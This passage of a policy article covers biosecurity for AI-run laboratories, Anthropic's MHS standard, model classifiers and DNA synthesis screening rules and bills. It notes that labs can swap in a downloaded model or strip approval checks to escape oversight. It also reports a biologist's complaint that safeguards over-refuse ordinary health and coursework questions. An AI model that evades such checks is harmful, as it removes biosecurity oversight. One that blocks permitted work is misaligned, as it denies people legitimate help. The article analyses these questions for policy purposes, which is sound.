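An authorisation record shows who approved an experiment and for what purpose. The audit logs that MHS's security critics asked for would show which commands the machines received, but even a complete log may not reveal who decided the work was acceptable. Records don't stop misuse by themselves, but they help investigators afterwards and may deter people who know their name is attached to a request. They also contain commercially sensitive information, which a drug company might not want a provider to keep for years.

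These proposals are at an early stage. In November 2026 Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity non-profit, announced a programme that will start with certain physical materials and services such as automated laboratories and contract research companies. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) also say they want better ways to report signs of misuse to law enforcement. A laboratory that turns away a suspicious customer may now have no established way to tell anyone.

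### Model safeguards and open standards

AI companies can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor conversations with separate programs called classifiers, and ban accounts. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stronger protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4. They were meant to make the model harder to use for catastrophic harm and to stop anyone from stealing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), in October the company finished an automated system for testing its chemical and biological classifiers, ahead of a January 2027 target.

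These safeguards apply only to people who use that company's models. MHS works with any model, so it doesn't include Claude's safeguards. Anthropic can monitor what people ask Claude to do when a laboratory connects it to its instruments. But if the laboratory replaces Claude with a downloaded model, the same drivers will accept the same commands, and Anthropic will have no requests to monitor and no account to ban.

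An MHS driver cannot identify a harmful experiment from the commands it receives. For example, the command to warm a water bath to 30°C is the same whether the bath holds a vaccine candidate or something harmful. The driver could require proof that somebody had approved the experiment, but Anthropic has not said whether MHS supports this. If the standard is open source, a laboratory that owns its equipment could remove the requirement.

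Keeping MHS closed would not solve the problem either, because SiLA 2 is already an open standard and agents had run laboratory equipment for years before MHS. An open standard could help, because a cloud provider or equipment maker could build an approval check once and use it with many devices. But the check would protect only the laboratories that installed it, whether by choice or because a law required it.

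### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic says in its announcement of MHS that it is developing a "physical safety roadmap" to strengthen its safeguards policy and enforcement against misuse. The announcement describes the roadmap in one sentence that doesn't mention biology, so it is unclear how much of the roadmap will concern biosecurity, or whether it will cover laboratories that use MHS with another company's model.

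Anthropic also promised to release findings from the research preview when it makes MHS open source, as part of its guidance on using the standard safely. As of early December 2026, neither the roadmap nor the findings appear to be public, and MHS does not appear to be open source. Anthropic gave no dates for these releases.

If the findings come out on the same day as the standard, as planned, outside specialists will first read them when anyone can already download MHS and Anthropic can no longer withdraw it. Publishing the findings a few months earlier would give specialists time to object. For the roadmap itself, Anthropic could follow its existing Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals with target dates and includes a public record of those Anthropic has completed or changed.

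### Testing the complete system

A safeguard that works in a conversation may not work in a laboratory. Turner argues that tests should measure what a user can do with the model, the software and the machines together, and that the AI agents tested must be able to act, not only write text. The tests should also check whether screening recognises risky or prohibited experiments before they run.

Testers would need to report both how many prohibited proposals the system missed and how many harmless ones it stopped, because a system that rejected everything would miss nothing but be useless. Screening tests are fairly cheap because they end before the experiment starts. Measuring how much the system helps beginners would cost far more, since it would need a working laboratory and many participants, as the Active Site trial did.

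No law or standard appears to require such tests of autonomous laboratories. It is also unclear who should pay for them when one company makes the model, another makes the instruments and a third runs the laboratory.

### Screening DNA orders

The most developed safeguard is the screening of synthetic DNA. Biologists can order DNA from a company by sending it a genetic sequence, or make the DNA themselves with a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that prints DNA in the laboratory. The supplier compares each requested sequence with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and checks that the customer is legitimate. Screening works the same way regardless of which AI model the customer used, or whether a person or a robot will handle the DNA.

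DNA companies formed a consortium in 2009 to develop voluntary safeguards, and federal guidance followed in 2010. Edward You, who represented the FBI in that work, recalls in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that the group wanted to know what people were ordering and with what intent. Its members had more expertise on what was being ordered and did much less on intent. He now thinks the group should have included people who understood logistics and the relationship between customers and vendors.

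On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national DNA screening policy, 15 months after the deadline set by an executive order. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST, the US standards institute, will write the standards and test both the screening software and the suppliers. Suppliers previously attested to their own compliance. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

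New benchtop synthesisers will have to block any job that approved screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Unlike the limits in an MHS driver, this requirement puts a biosecurity check inside the machine. The check is possible because a synthesiser receives the sequence it is about to make. There is no comparable list for checking the volumes and positions sent to a liquid handler, which are all it receives.

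Institutions have a strong reason to comply because they can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks the policy will make DNA harder to misuse but will add a great deal of work for biosafety officers. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, also reports that Drew Endy of Stanford worries that NIST must do a lot in a short time without guaranteed funding, though he still considers the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

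The policy does not cover private companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals. A future administration could also revise it. Only Congress can extend the requirement to everyone, and it had not done so by early December 2026. Three bills are relevant:

- The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 January. It would make the Commerce Department write binding rules on screening orders and customers. A summary by PolicyRisk (2026) gives maximum penalties of $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations.
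- H.R. 10197, introduced in the House on 31 August, also aims to improve the security of DNA synthesis. PolicySoup (2026), which tracks bills, lists it as referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee.
- The narrower *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026) (H.R. 3029) concerns NIST's work on screening. The House listed it for the floor in the week of 20 July, but it does not appear to have become law.

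NTI wants the sponsors of the first two bills to combine them and pass the result early in the next Congress, which starts in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so supporters would have to reintroduce the text.

### The appeal to Congress

*In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, an open letter of 3 June 2026, called on Congress to pass a law in its current session making such screening mandatory. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), which organised the letter with the Institute for Progress, says the signatories include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as well as Nobel laureates, national security experts and leaders of American companies that make DNA.

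In the letter reprinted by GEN (2026), the signatories call the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed" but say the trend is hard to dispute. They add that support for screening doesn't depend on a particular view of AI, because scientists and governments have recognised the case for it for decades. They also want suppliers to keep records so that investigators can trace a threat back to its source.

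The chief executives asked for a law that would mostly bind another industry. If DNA suppliers provide a reliable barrier, AI companies may face less pressure to restrict their models. That doesn't make the proposal a bad one, and some DNA makers support it for commercial reasons. A supplier that pays for screening now competes with others that skip it, and a universal rule would remove that disadvantage.

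Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, sees a risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Established suppliers could, for example, favour requirements that they already meet but a new competitor could not afford. Hopkins also expects American rules to have effects abroad, since foreign suppliers would have to follow them to sell to American customers. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives.

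### The case against restrictions

Many biologists have more experience with safeguards that block their work than with biological threats. After Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, an anonymous biologist complained in a guest post for Cremieux, *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, that the model's safeguards blocked even simple questions, including ones about personal health and undergraduate coursework. The author argues that AI would contribute much less to medicine if every new model had the same restrictions.

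False alarms of this kind are hard to avoid because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose ten of every million biology questions are dangerous, and a filter catches 90% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. For every million questions, it would stop nine dangerous ones and about 10,000 legitimate ones. A company can reduce the number of false alarms by giving verified scientists wider access, as Anthropic does with its Mythos models, but a student with a coursework question will not usually qualify.

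The biologist's second argument is that nobody has proved the danger. All technology has good and bad uses, the biologist argues, so people who want special rules for AI should have to show that it is unusually harmful. According to the post, Anthropic has not shown this, partly because outsiders can't inspect its biological tests. The biologist examined BioMysteryBench, a public biology benchmark from Anthropic, and reports finding several errors within an hour, including a question about which human organ some data came from when the genes were from a mouse.

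The complaint about closed tests is fair, and Ho and Berg had made a similar one. The errors in BioMysteryBench are weaker evidence, because the benchmark measures skill in analysing biological data, not the risk of misuse. The author also concedes that some of the criticisms may be mistaken and that the private tests could be good.

The post also argues that progress in biology is gradual, because even a very intelligent model has to wait for slow experiments, so society could respond to problems as they appear. This uses the wet-lab bottleneck as a reason for fewer rules. The argument supports waiting when people can still reverse a decision, but it is less persuasive for a model or a standard that anyone can download.

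The objections apply less to DNA screening than to model filters, because screening affects only people who order DNA and doesn't stop anyone from asking a question. Many leading American companies already follow the standards in the Senate bill, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026), which welcomed the bill. *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* (2026), an article in the Washington Examiner, argues that screening serves both economic and security interests. Both sources support screening, and neither shows what it would cost a small supplier. Screening would also delay some customers more than others. Scientists who develop vaccines and tests have legitimate reasons to order sequences from dangerous organisms, so their orders are among the most likely to need a closer check.

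Even supporters disagree about how much to expect from screening. Monrad and colleagues' goal for 2030 is for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, while DNA stays cheap and easy for legitimate customers to get. They say they would give screening lower priority if technical progress made it much less reliable.

### Using AI for defence

In the Chinese report by 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins calls DNA screening necessary but "only one of many" measures. She would spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which help whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) similarly treat prevention as one of several tasks, along with detecting an outbreak, finding out who caused it, responding to it and keeping society working.

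AI can already help with some of this. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) says that the World Health Organization's Africa office uses Claude to write its situation report on an outbreak in under an hour, a task that used to take up to a day. Vaccine experts have used Claude to compare proposals for vaccine candidates more quickly. In Burkina Faso, a team turned clinic registers into digital dashboards, which revealed a spike in pneumonia cases. These are Anthropic's own examples, and they measure time saved, not lives saved. But You argues that such uses deserve at least as much attention as the threats.

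Defensive measures are useful however much skill an attacker needs. A hospital with spare beds and a working test helps whether the outbreak began with an expert, a beginner or an animal. However, the wet-lab bottleneck also slows defenders. A model can suggest a vaccine in minutes, but people still have to make it, test it in volunteers and manufacture millions of doses. Autonomous laboratories could shorten the early part of that work, and providers can easily verify customers such as public health institutes and vaccine companies.
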